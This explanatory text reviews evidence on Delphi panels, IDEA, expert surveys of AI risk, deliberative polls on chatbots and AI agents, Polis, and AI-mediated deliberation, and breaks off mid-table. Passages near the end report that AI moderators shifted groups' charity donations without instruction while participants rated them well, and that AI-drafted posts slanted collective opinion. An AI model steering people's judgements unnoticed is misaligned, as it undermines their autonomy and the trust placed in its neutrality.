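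Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the controlled studies published up to then and counted the results.

| Delphi groups compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statistical average of separate answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

If Delphi made no difference, it would by chance win at least 12 of 14 comparisons that weren't ties about one time in 150. It would win at least five of six comparisons with discussion about one time in nine, so the evidence that it beats discussion is much weaker. These counts give every study the same weight and don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

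The studies often tested something different from the method RAND designed. Rowe and Wright found that researchers didn't properly control how much the panellists knew or what kind of feedback they got, and thought that a Delphi run to the original specification might do better than the laboratory versions. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, adds that few studies have checked Delphi's accuracy and that these often don't describe the relevant conditions.

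The comparisons with discussion are also weak evidence for Delphi. In one of Dalkey's experiments, groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others face to face. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic figures better than groups that talked freely, and only two worse. But Campbell's discussion groups had no leader, spent a fixed time on each question and had to take an open poll, which is not how a competent committee works. In a study by Farquhar from the same period, face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups at a complex software estimation task.

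### What makes people change their answers?

Dalkey divided each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate than the swingers', so the group's average usually moved towards the truth, as it did in Becker and colleagues' online networks.

This explains only part of the improvement. The whole group's average beat the holdouts' average on 94 questions in the first round and on 125 in the second, which couldn't happen if the swingers had only moved towards the average. Some of them must have used knowledge they had left out of their first answers. Dalkey described a strong pull on each person towards the median and a much weaker one towards the truth.

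The stronger pull makes the final round look more reliable than it is. In the first round, groups whose answers were close together were usually more accurate. After feedback, the same amount of agreement went with larger errors, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. The spread of the first-round answers is therefore a better measure of a panel's uncertainty than the final spread, even if the final median is the better estimate.

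Dalkey also asked students to rate their own confidence or competence on each question. Selecting the students with the highest ratings didn't produce a more accurate subgroup, but the group's average rating helped show which of its answers to trust. When the average rating was high and the first answers were close together, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15. When the rating was low and the answers were far apart, it was wrong by a factor of about 5.5.

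Holding firm is a less useful sign of accuracy when people have an interest to defend. In a Delphi study on farm and forestry policy, representatives of interest groups stuck to their opinions more than the other panellists.

### Should people see numbers or reasons?

Many organisers pass on people's reasons as well as their numbers, but when Dalkey tested this, the reasons did not improve accuracy. One group saw the medians and the middle half of the answers, and another saw the same figures plus a summary of the reasons given by people with unusual answers. In an earlier experiment, in which the groups saw reasons from the third round onwards, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse.

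These were small tests on almanac questions, where students had little to share except guesses. Dalkey cautioned that "hard information", which nobody in the experiments received, might have a different effect. The landlord's plan in the home robot example is hard information that the other forecasters can check, while a comment such as "people will never trust a robot" only repeats an opinion.

Sharing reasons also helps an organiser discover that people have interpreted a question differently, but it brings back some of the social pressure that anonymity removes. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright), a review of social psychology research, raises the concern that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status even though it is a poor guide to expertise. The organiser also has to choose and summarise the reasons, and could steer the group by doing so.

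### When confident people are wrong

The Delphi method depends on accurate people keeping their answers while others change theirs. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016) tested what happens when they don't. They asked 52 students five questions, ten times each, and between rounds showed each student how many of the people linked to them had chosen each answer.

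The students could choose one of two answers or "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong one earned nothing and "I am not sure" earned 6, so choosing an answer earned more on average only if a student was more than 60 per cent sure of it. Girard and colleagues called a question tricky if many students chose the wrong answer in the first round.

| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Right after ten rounds |
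|---|---|---|---|
| Which of four cards must you turn over to test a rule? | 25% | 46% | 27% |
| How long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? | 41% | 35% | 60% |
| Is the Great Wall of China the only man-made object visible from the Moon? | 41% | 27% | 59% |
| Does a picture have more white dots or black dots? | 25% | 16% | 82% |
| What is the name of a character in the *Fast and Furious* films? | 37% | 8% | 78% |

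At first, only a quarter of the students got the card puzzle right, and the same share got the dots right. Nine rounds of feedback more than tripled the share who were right about the dots but made almost no difference to the card puzzle. Most students who didn't know about the dots said so and could then follow the others, while most who got the card puzzle wrong thought they knew the answer.

Results on the dots question exaggerate how well the method works, because Girard and colleagues had told everyone that somebody in the group knew the answer. In a real panel, nobody can be sure of that.

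Across all five questions, about half of the students who began unsure ended with the right answer, compared with about a quarter of those who began with a wrong one. Girard and colleagues suggest a simple model in which people with definite answers keep them and the undecided join whichever side is larger. It predicts that 25 per cent will get the card puzzle right, close to the actual 27 per cent, but for the film character question it predicts 92 per cent when the actual figure was 78.

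Removing easily fooled people from the panel would not have solved this, because different students fell for different questions and only ten of the 52 never gave a wrong first answer. The form of the question may matter more. When another team asked the widget question and let people type a number, three of four connected groups quickly converged on the right answer, although most people started with the wrong one. A number is easier to check than a choice between "at least 50 minutes" and "less than 50 minutes".

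The experiment was small, gave the students only 30 seconds for each revision, and had no comparison group that answered ten times without feedback. It is still a reason to avoid Delphi for questions with a tempting wrong answer, unless people can check each other's reasoning.

### Does Delphi manufacture agreement?

RAND itself published the best-known attack on the method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended that governments and companies stop using it until it had been shown to work.

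Sackman's main criticism was that feedback produces agreement by suggestion. On a vague question, showing people the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer, and they know the organiser will publish a median as the group's best estimate. Even the most stubborn may eventually give in to spare everyone another round. Sackman considered agreement genuine only if people reached it by learning from each other and debating the issues.

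He compared Delphi to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it had moved, first alone and then in groups of two or three who could hear each other's answers. Within a few rounds each group settled on a shared figure, although the light had not moved.

The comparison with Sherif's experiments explains why answers converge, but not why they become more accurate. Sherif's groups could not get closer to the truth by adopting a norm, whereas the medians in Dalkey's experiments moved towards the truth more often than away from it. If a question has no checkable answer, a Delphi's results would look the same whether the group was adopting a norm or getting closer to the truth.

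One reply to Sackman is that Delphi doesn't need agreement, because the final median includes the answers of people who never revised them. This reply holds when organisers publish the remaining spread, but not when they present a narrow final range as evidence that the experts are sure. Both sides accept that Delphi puts pressure on participants to converge. Dalkey reported excessive convergence five years before Sackman's attack, and Bolger and Wright concluded much later that anonymity does not remove all of the pressure.

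Sackman also complained that Delphi questions were vague and that people answered them hastily. He timed himself on a 207-question questionnaire and finished in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds a question. In a study of future home information services, the first estimates of the average value of one kind of cashless transaction ran from 1 cent to $100, probably because respondents imagined different services. A second round can bring such answers closer together even if nobody has clarified the question.

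Evidence since 1974 favours Delphi over a plain average more than Sackman expected, but most of it comes from questions with known answers. His objections still apply to vague questions about the distant future, which many organisations use Delphi to answer.

### IDEA, a Delphi with discussion

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". People research the question and write down a private estimate. They then see each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to bring out differences in evidence and interpretation rather than to get everyone to agree. Each person then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

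*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends IDEA, a modified Delphi method, with a four-step question format meant to reduce overconfidence. For each estimate, people give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Thinking about the limits first makes it harder to settle on one figure too early.

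Dalkey's experiments give some support for asking participants for a range. In two of them, students gave low, middle and high estimates, and between rounds the group's answer improved on 24 questions and got worse on six. But in one of the two, the organisers fed back means instead of medians to a group that tended to guess too low, which probably helped.

Having group members make private estimates before and after a discussion doesn't guarantee accurate results. The small groups that judged COVID-19 preprints worked in much this way and didn't clearly do better than always predicting success. That study didn't compare IDEA with Delphi, though, so we can't tell from it whether the discussion helped or hurt.

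### How well has Delphi forecast technology?

Delphi became famous through a 1964 RAND study in which Theodore Gordon and Helmer asked panels of experts about the long-range future. The forecasts that came true include organ transplants, oral contraceptives, centralised data banks, automated translation and more reliable weather forecasts. The failures include controlled fusion power, limited control of the weather, general biochemical immunisation against disease and a crewed landing on Mars. The panels also expected fewer than 6 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion.

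A list like this may make the method look better than it was. The United States had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, and surgeons had transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954, so those forecasts were about the spread of existing technologies. The list also leaves out how many years early or late each forecast was, which is most of what a planner needs to know.

Japan has run national Delphi surveys of future technology since 1971, the longest series of this kind. Any figure for the share of such forecasts that came true depends on whether late or partial arrivals count. If 30 of 100 forecast technologies arrive in full by the expected date, 40 arrive late or only in part, and 30 don't arrive, the success rate is 70 per cent with the late and partial arrivals included and 30 per cent without them.

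Neither figure would show that the repeated rounds helped. For that, the organisers would need to compare the accuracy of the first-round medians, the final medians and a simple rule such as extending recent trends. As Sackman pointed out, Campbell's test of economic forecasts also lacked these comparisons, although the past figures needed to extend the trends were available.

### Delphi studies of AI risk

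For the largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries and asked which harms from AI they expect by 2030. Of these, 214 finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. The participants were researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI risk.

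Some panellists volunteered through a public form, and others were recruited through colleagues or professional networks. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20 per cent completed the survey. Among panellists who gave a region, 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that the panellists were not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

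Panel members estimated the severity only of risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each of the 24 risks. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and read other people's reasons. The forms already contained their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

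Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel gave a catastrophic outcome by 2030 a mean probability of 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. The mean was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The medians might have been much lower, because the experts disagreed most about these extreme outcomes.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and many will be hard to score even in 2030. Financial losses can be added up, but whether "global democratic collapse", another example of a catastrophic outcome, has happened is a matter of judgement. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under two of the risks. The forecasts also assume no extra measures against AI risk, so if governments take some, the conditions the experts were forecasting for won't occur.

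Other answers in the study are not forecasts. The panel gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle. Dalkey had noticed decades earlier that feedback barely changed people's personal value judgements. Feedback doesn't always change forecasts either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts remained far apart on the risk of human extinction from AI after months of exchanging arguments.

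Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked a much smaller panel of nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help criminals carry out one type of attack. In two rounds, with a facilitated discussion in between, the experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds, given an AI system that can do hacking tasks of a certain difficulty. They disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, and the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

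The researchers also put the questions to simulated experts, language models instructed to answer as different kinds of specialist. The models' probabilities were similar to the human panel's, but the models often expected smaller increases in the number and cost of attacks. Nobody knows which forecasts were more accurate, because investigators seldom learn about failed attacks, and one successful attack is consistent with a success rate of either 5 or 50 per cent.

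In *Scalable Delphi*, Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz (2026) asked panels of five simulated experts for predictions that could be scored: how often particular AI systems succeed on three published sets of hacking tasks, given the other systems' results. Panels using the two most advanced models missed by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, while simply predicting the average of the other results missed by 12 to 20. The experts' ranges were less reliable, containing the true figure between 39 and 80 per cent of the time.

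Predicting one test score from others is much easier than estimating how many criminals will use AI, so this success is only weak evidence that the method can make the harder kind of estimate. The written reasons did prove useful to Lorenz and Fritz when their simulated panels disagreed with human experts about a ransomware attack. The reasons showed that the question was ambiguous, and a clearer wording produced consistent estimates. But the scored predictions are not evidence that repeated rounds improve accuracy, because the simulated experts answered each of those questions only once.

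## What does discussion do to public judgement about AI?

Discussion can make a crowd's estimates more accurate if people talk in small, separate groups and someone averages the groups' answers. It can also push like-minded people towards more extreme views. When members of the public spend a weekend discussing how AI should behave, they change some of their views, but we can't tell from the events held so far whether they learned something, gave way to their group or followed the organiser's briefing. AI programs now moderate some of these discussions. In one experiment they changed how groups divided money between charities, while participants reported more trust in the process.

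### Four small groups against 1,400 people

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone had 20 seconds to answer each of eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

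The researchers had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of the answers agreed by four groups had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. One group's answer, or the average of two groups' answers, was no more accurate than the average of the same number of people's first guesses.

Most of the error left in an average of 1,400 guesses is shared bias, and discussion seems to have removed some of it. The answers that groups agreed on were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the overall result. Answering a second time made little difference on questions that people had not discussed, where averaging the second answers instead of the first cut the error by less than 3 per cent.

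After discussion, people's answers were closer to those of others in their group, but the differences between groups grew, so errors could still cancel when answers were averaged across groups. The average of five people's revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first guesses.

Navajas and colleagues tried to reproduce the groups' agreed answers with seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. All seven were less accurate than the groups. In a later laboratory experiment, 100 people said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together. But people don't always remember accurately how they reached a decision, so it helps to read what they said at the time.

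Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, moved the experiment to text chatrooms. Their first study put 500 people in groups of four and gave them up to five minutes for each question. The plain average of a group's first guesses had an error of 1.18 times the typical spread of guesses on a question, while the group's agreed answer had an error of 0.72 times that spread.

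Some groups exchanged their first guesses and combined them. Others set the guesses aside and broke the question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might suppose that it is as tall as a building with 100 storeys of 3.5 metres each, which gives 350 metres, within 30 metres of the actual height. Groups that did more of this kind of reasoning made smaller errors, though the correlation was only −0.20. Before discussion, these groups had been no more accurate than the others.

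To test whether the method itself helped, the researchers put 240 more people into 60 groups. They told half the groups to break the problem down and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that broke the problem down did better by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, with a 95 per cent interval from slightly worse to moderately better. The evidence that breaking the problem down beats combining guesses is much weaker than the evidence that discussion beats a plain average.

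In a third study, all 160 participants were told to break the problems down, half of them in groups of four and half alone. Those who worked in groups gave more accurate answers afterwards. They also wrote phrases such as "too much" and "too little" more often, which suggests they were correcting each other's assumptions.

This could help with some forecasts about AI. A group forecasting home robots might estimate that half of households will be able to afford one in ten years and that 40 per cent of those will want one, which makes 20 per cent. Somebody who knows about battery prices can then challenge the first figure without disputing the whole forecast. But both experiments used questions whose answers somebody could look up, not forecasts of future events. The chatroom participants were also volunteers in Argentina, recruited largely through a university and social media.

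### When discussion makes people more extreme

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group that already leans one way to lean further that way after talking. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed this in a small experiment in Colorado in 2005. They assembled about 60 people in ten groups, some from Boulder, a liberal city, and others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and screened them to make sure they fitted their city's reputation.

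The groups discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a treaty on global warming. Participants recorded their views anonymously before and after, and even in these answers the liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened.

Discussion can move a group towards its majority view without anyone being irrational. Suppose four members of a group of five favour a ban on some use of AI, and each member offers one argument for their own side. Everyone hears four arguments for the ban and one against, so even a fair-minded listener will tend to move towards supporting the ban. People may also move that way because they want the others' approval.

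The Colorado groups were like-minded by design, so the experiment exaggerates what would happen in a random sample of the public. The type of question matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews research on human groups, including a 2019 study by Becker and others in which social influence made politically biased crowds more accurate and less polarised. That study used questions with correct answers, whereas the question of civil unions has no correct answer that could move both cities in the same direction. The review also cites work by Baccini and others suggesting that small groups can be more likely than large ones to reach the truth, depending on how strong people's biases are.

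Public meetings about AI often attract people who are already worried or enthusiastic. If each group talks mostly among itself, the organiser may end up with two confident, opposite conclusions, neither of which would show what a mixed group would have thought.

### How a deliberative poll works

The deliberative poll is meant to avoid this. James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed it in the late 1980s, and organisers have since used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy Technologies. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire and receives a balanced briefing. Participants then discuss the issues in small moderated groups, without having to reach agreement, and put questions to experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, they answer the same questionnaire again in private.

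A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly selected people and gives them evidence, but it is usually smaller, meets for longer and works towards joint recommendations. An assembly can show what informed citizens are prepared to accept as a group, but it can't show how many of them changed their minds unless it also surveys them privately before and after.

The largest deliberative poll on AI that has a published control group took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta, which makes AI chatbots, ran it with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. In the poll, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat users (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.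 A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires but got no briefing and did not take part in the event.

The briefing contained all the answers, but people learned only some of them. After the event, 60 per cent of the Germans knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate (to state something false as if it were true), up from 40 per cent. The share rose from 34 to 50 per cent among Americans and from 25 to 33 per cent among Brazilians. But only 37 per cent of the Americans could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work, and the Brazilians did slightly worse on that question than before.

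The table shows how opinions changed on some of the proposals. Each figure is the change in participants' average rating, on a scale of up to 10, minus the change in the control group's average rating. An asterisk marks a difference that the researchers found statistically significant.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
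| They may do so if the user knows and can delete the history | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Chatbots should draw mainly on the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Informed users may have romantic relationships with chatbots | −0.35 | +0.60* | −0.08 | +0.11 |

The results on chatbots using past conversations are the most convincing, because opinion shifted the same way in all four countries. People became less willing to let a chatbot use their conversations secretly, and more willing if they knew about it and could delete the record. On romantic relationships, opinion shifted in different directions across the countries.

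Across all 38 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 152 differences were significant, when chance would produce about eight. Only four of the 30 were in the United States, where chance would produce about two, so the event had little detectable effect on Americans beyond that of answering a questionnaire twice.

Even some of the 30 are doubtful, because the control group was not fully comparable. Only 39 per cent of the people invited to the event took part, compared with 74 per cent of those asked to be controls, and people who give up a weekend to discuss chatbots may differ from those who don't. In Germany, participants started 1.1 points below the control group on romantic relationships and 0.7 points below it on national organisations. Five of Germany's eight significant shifts closed a gap like this. Any part of a gap that comes from random variation in people's answers will tend to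 shrink the next time they answer, even without discussion. This can't explain the Spanish shift on deletable histories, because the two groups started level.

The significance tests also treated every participant as independent, although people talked in small groups. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers within groups of ten would make the margin of error nearly 40 per cent wider than the tests assumed.

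### Did people learn, conform or follow the briefing?

A control group that stays at home can show that an event changed opinions, but not which part of the event changed them. Participants in the 2023 forum read a briefing, heard experts, talked to strangers and, in many cases, tried a chatbot for the first time. The share who had used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points. Trying a chatbot could itself explain why more participants in every country said afterwards that AI had a positive impact.

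An organiser could separate some of these causes by randomly assigning people to four groups after they turn up. The first group only answers the questionnaire twice. The second also reads the briefing. The third reads the briefing and sees how the members of a small group answered, without talking to them. The fourth reads the briefing and discusses it. The table shows three invented results, giving the percentage of each group that supports a rule at the end.

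| Group | If the briefing persuaded people | If people conformed | If discussion persuaded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Briefing | 53 | 43 | 43 |
| Briefing and others' answers | 54 | 53 | 44 |
| Briefing and discussion | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The 2023 forum had only the top and bottom rows, which are the same in all three cases.

This design would still not show whether a persuasive briefing was fair. To test that, the organiser could commission two briefings from people who disagree and give each to half of the participants. If the two halves end up with very different views, those views depend on who wrote the briefing. In the discussion group, it would still be hard to tell whether argument or social pressure had changed people's minds. Asking people again privately a few months later would help, because a view adopted to please a group is less likely to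 last.

Existing forums could check, without a new experiment, whether people change their views to conform with their group or because the briefing persuades them. If people conform, each small group should move towards its own starting average, so groups that began on opposite sides should move in opposite directions. If the briefing persuades them, most groups should move the same way wherever they began.

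### Later polls on AI agents and AI law

Stanford's later polls moved from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Participants in an October 2024 forum with Meta discussed how far agents should act on their own initiative and how they should interact with users, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash supported a November 2025 forum of 503 people in the United States and India.

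Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as the agent asking for approval before finishing an action. The announcement gives no control-group results, so it is unclear how much of this openness came from the discussion.

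The sponsors' agenda may also have mattered. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that people will use agents, so the forum is a better guide to which safeguards people want than to how many would rather companies held agents back. Outside groups did vet the briefing, including the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a round of Global Dialogues, its own international consultation, on how much people trust agents.

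*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, respectively. The design is sound for the national sample, but a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the Colorado sample could show only large differences.

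### Voting without replying

Polis is an online tool that collects opinions from large numbers of people. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but cannot reply to them. The software groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts Polis with tools that write a single consensus statement, because Polis shows how people disagree as well as where they agree.

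To find points of agreement, Polis in effect multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement.

| Statement | Enthusiasts who agree | Sceptics who agree | Everyone | The two shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should decide when to release new models | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.05 |
| Companies should have to report serious accidents | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.53 |

An ordinary vote would rank the statement on releases first because there are four times as many enthusiasts, but Polis would rank the statement on accidents first by a wide margin.

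The best-known use of Polis was in vTaiwan, a 2015 public consultation on how Taiwan's government should regulate Uber. Participants split into supporters and opponents, but they largely agreed on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. The government drew on these points of agreement when it wrote new rules. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* also includes a deliberative poll held in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information.

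Polis leaves less room for group pressure than a meeting does because people vote on one statement at a time and can't reply to each other. People also learn less, because they get no briefing and have no experts to question. Participants are usually volunteers, so the size of each group reflects who took part rather than how common its views are among the public. Multiplying the groups' shares of agreement also rewards vague statements. Nearly everybody would agree that AI should be safe, but that gives a government little guidance on what to require.

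Some organisers now want language models to sort and summarise the statements. *Agora* (2026) mentions research suggesting that this could make much larger consultations manageable, but warns of bias and of giving too much power to whoever interprets the results. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) lends some support to these concerns. It found that language models' summaries tended to under-represent minority views, which consultations already miss most easily.

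### An AI that writes the group's statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind and several universities, trained an AI system to mediate discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, they named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

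Typically, five people take part, and they never speak to each other. Each privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the most successful drafts. Members rank these drafts, privately criticise the winner in writing and receive revised versions.

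In 75 test groups, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so this is a modest win over amateurs. More importantly, group members moved towards the same side, which widened the gap between the shares of members on each side by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

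In a comparison experiment, people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their groups didn't converge at all, so seeing what others thought was not enough. In the main experiments, the majority side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. This drift towards the majority could be conformity, but the AI did not simply repeat the majority's view. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29 per cent of members, and the revised statements gave their opinions a weight of about 36 per cent.

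Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, which they called a virtual citizens' assembly, although it had no expert witnesses. Separate groups discussed the same nine questions. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population, from 39 to 51 per cent for making asylum easier, and from 42 to 57 per cent for encouraging national pride. Views on Brexit did not change.

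Nobody had received a briefing, so that can't explain why the groups moved in the same direction. The participants may have found the same arguments convincing, or the AI may have steered every group the same way. The researchers checked whether groups that saw statements leaning further towards one side also moved further that way. They found a slight tendency that could be chance, so their data don't rule out a small influence. The groups never met, but they were less independent than they look because they all had the same AI mediator. A stronger test would give some groups a statement that the AI had written from another group's opinions. If those groups converged just as much, the convergence would come from the AI's fluent writing rather than from common ground between the members.

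*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this by defining common ground as what people accept for the sake of the conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. But the groups' private ratings also moved, so the procedure changed more than what people were willing to accept in conversation.

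The system also does not check facts. If five people share a false belief about AI, it can turn that belief into a clear, persuasive statement that all five endorse.

### Can an AI moderator steer a group?

Other systems join a live conversation. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose the best of three candidates for a university job. Each person saw some facts that the others didn't, which made a different candidate look best to each of them, so a group could find the right one only by pooling what its members knew. The AI moderator, which wasn't given the answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and raised objections when the group seemed to agree too soon.

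Of the groups without the AI, 33 per cent chose correctly, compared with 57 per cent of those with it, whether it messaged the whole group or each member privately. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore have come from getting people to agree rather than helping them find the answer.

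The conditions were also ideal for a moderator, whereas people at a public forum on AI mostly have the same briefing, so there may be fewer hidden facts to draw out. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) found a more limited benefit in another experiment, in which an AI moderator affected what information entered the discussion but not how the group used it. Participants also found the AI more distracting than a human moderator.

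When there is no correct answer, a moderator's influence is harder to detect. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities. AI moderators did not significantly increase agreement, partly because the groups already agreed closely without them, but they did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with one type of AI moderator, and 3.8 points lower with another, than in groups with no moderator. Each discussion covered three charities, so an average share was a third of the money, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

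Nobody had told the AI to favour any charity. Parisi and colleagues think its summaries repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more like the group's own view. They looked for this effect only after planning the main study, and they tested nine charities, but the result for the Global Fund for Women is so strong that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Participants preferred the discussions with an AI moderator, often because they felt it included everyone, but quieter people didn't speak a larger share of the time. Organisers of public forums usually ask participants to rate the event, and those in the 2023 forum rated it 8 out of 10 or higher. The charity experiment suggests that high ratings are no evidence that a moderator was neutral. A better check is to run some groups with a different moderator, or none, and compare their conclusions.

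AI can influence a discussion by changing what people write before they post it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models introduced a slant, which varied by topic, when they drafted or improved people's posts. If most participants in an online forum ask an AI to polish their comments, the whole discussion could lean in a direction that few of them chose.

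Using an AI moderator may also discourage sceptics from joining a forum about AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation with an AI moderator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The study asked about willingness and did not test a real system. If real invitations have the same effect, many sceptics will drop out before the first questionnaire, and weighting by age or education won't correct for their absence. An organiser could measure the loss by telling a random half of the people invited that the moderator will be human, then comparing who accepts in each half.

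## What do surveys of AI risk measure when no outcome can be scored?

Surveys of AI risk mostly measure how people feel about AI, and the percentages depend heavily on the wording. In polls of Americans, more people are worried than hopeful however the pollster asks, but the number who are worried and the strength of their worry vary between polls. Experts' probabilities also differ widely. In 2023, two groups spent eight weeks considering each other's arguments about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They ended with median forecasts of 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, and nobody can score either yet.

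### Worried when asked

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of US adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent feel more excited than concerned. Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the overall figure has hardly changed since.

Questions about human survival get higher figures still. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But almost nobody raises the subject unprompted. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's top problem in their own words, and its *Most Important Problem* shows that no more than 1 per cent named computers and technology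 in any month from March to September 2026. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters with results between these extremes.

| What the poll asked about | Result |
|---|---|
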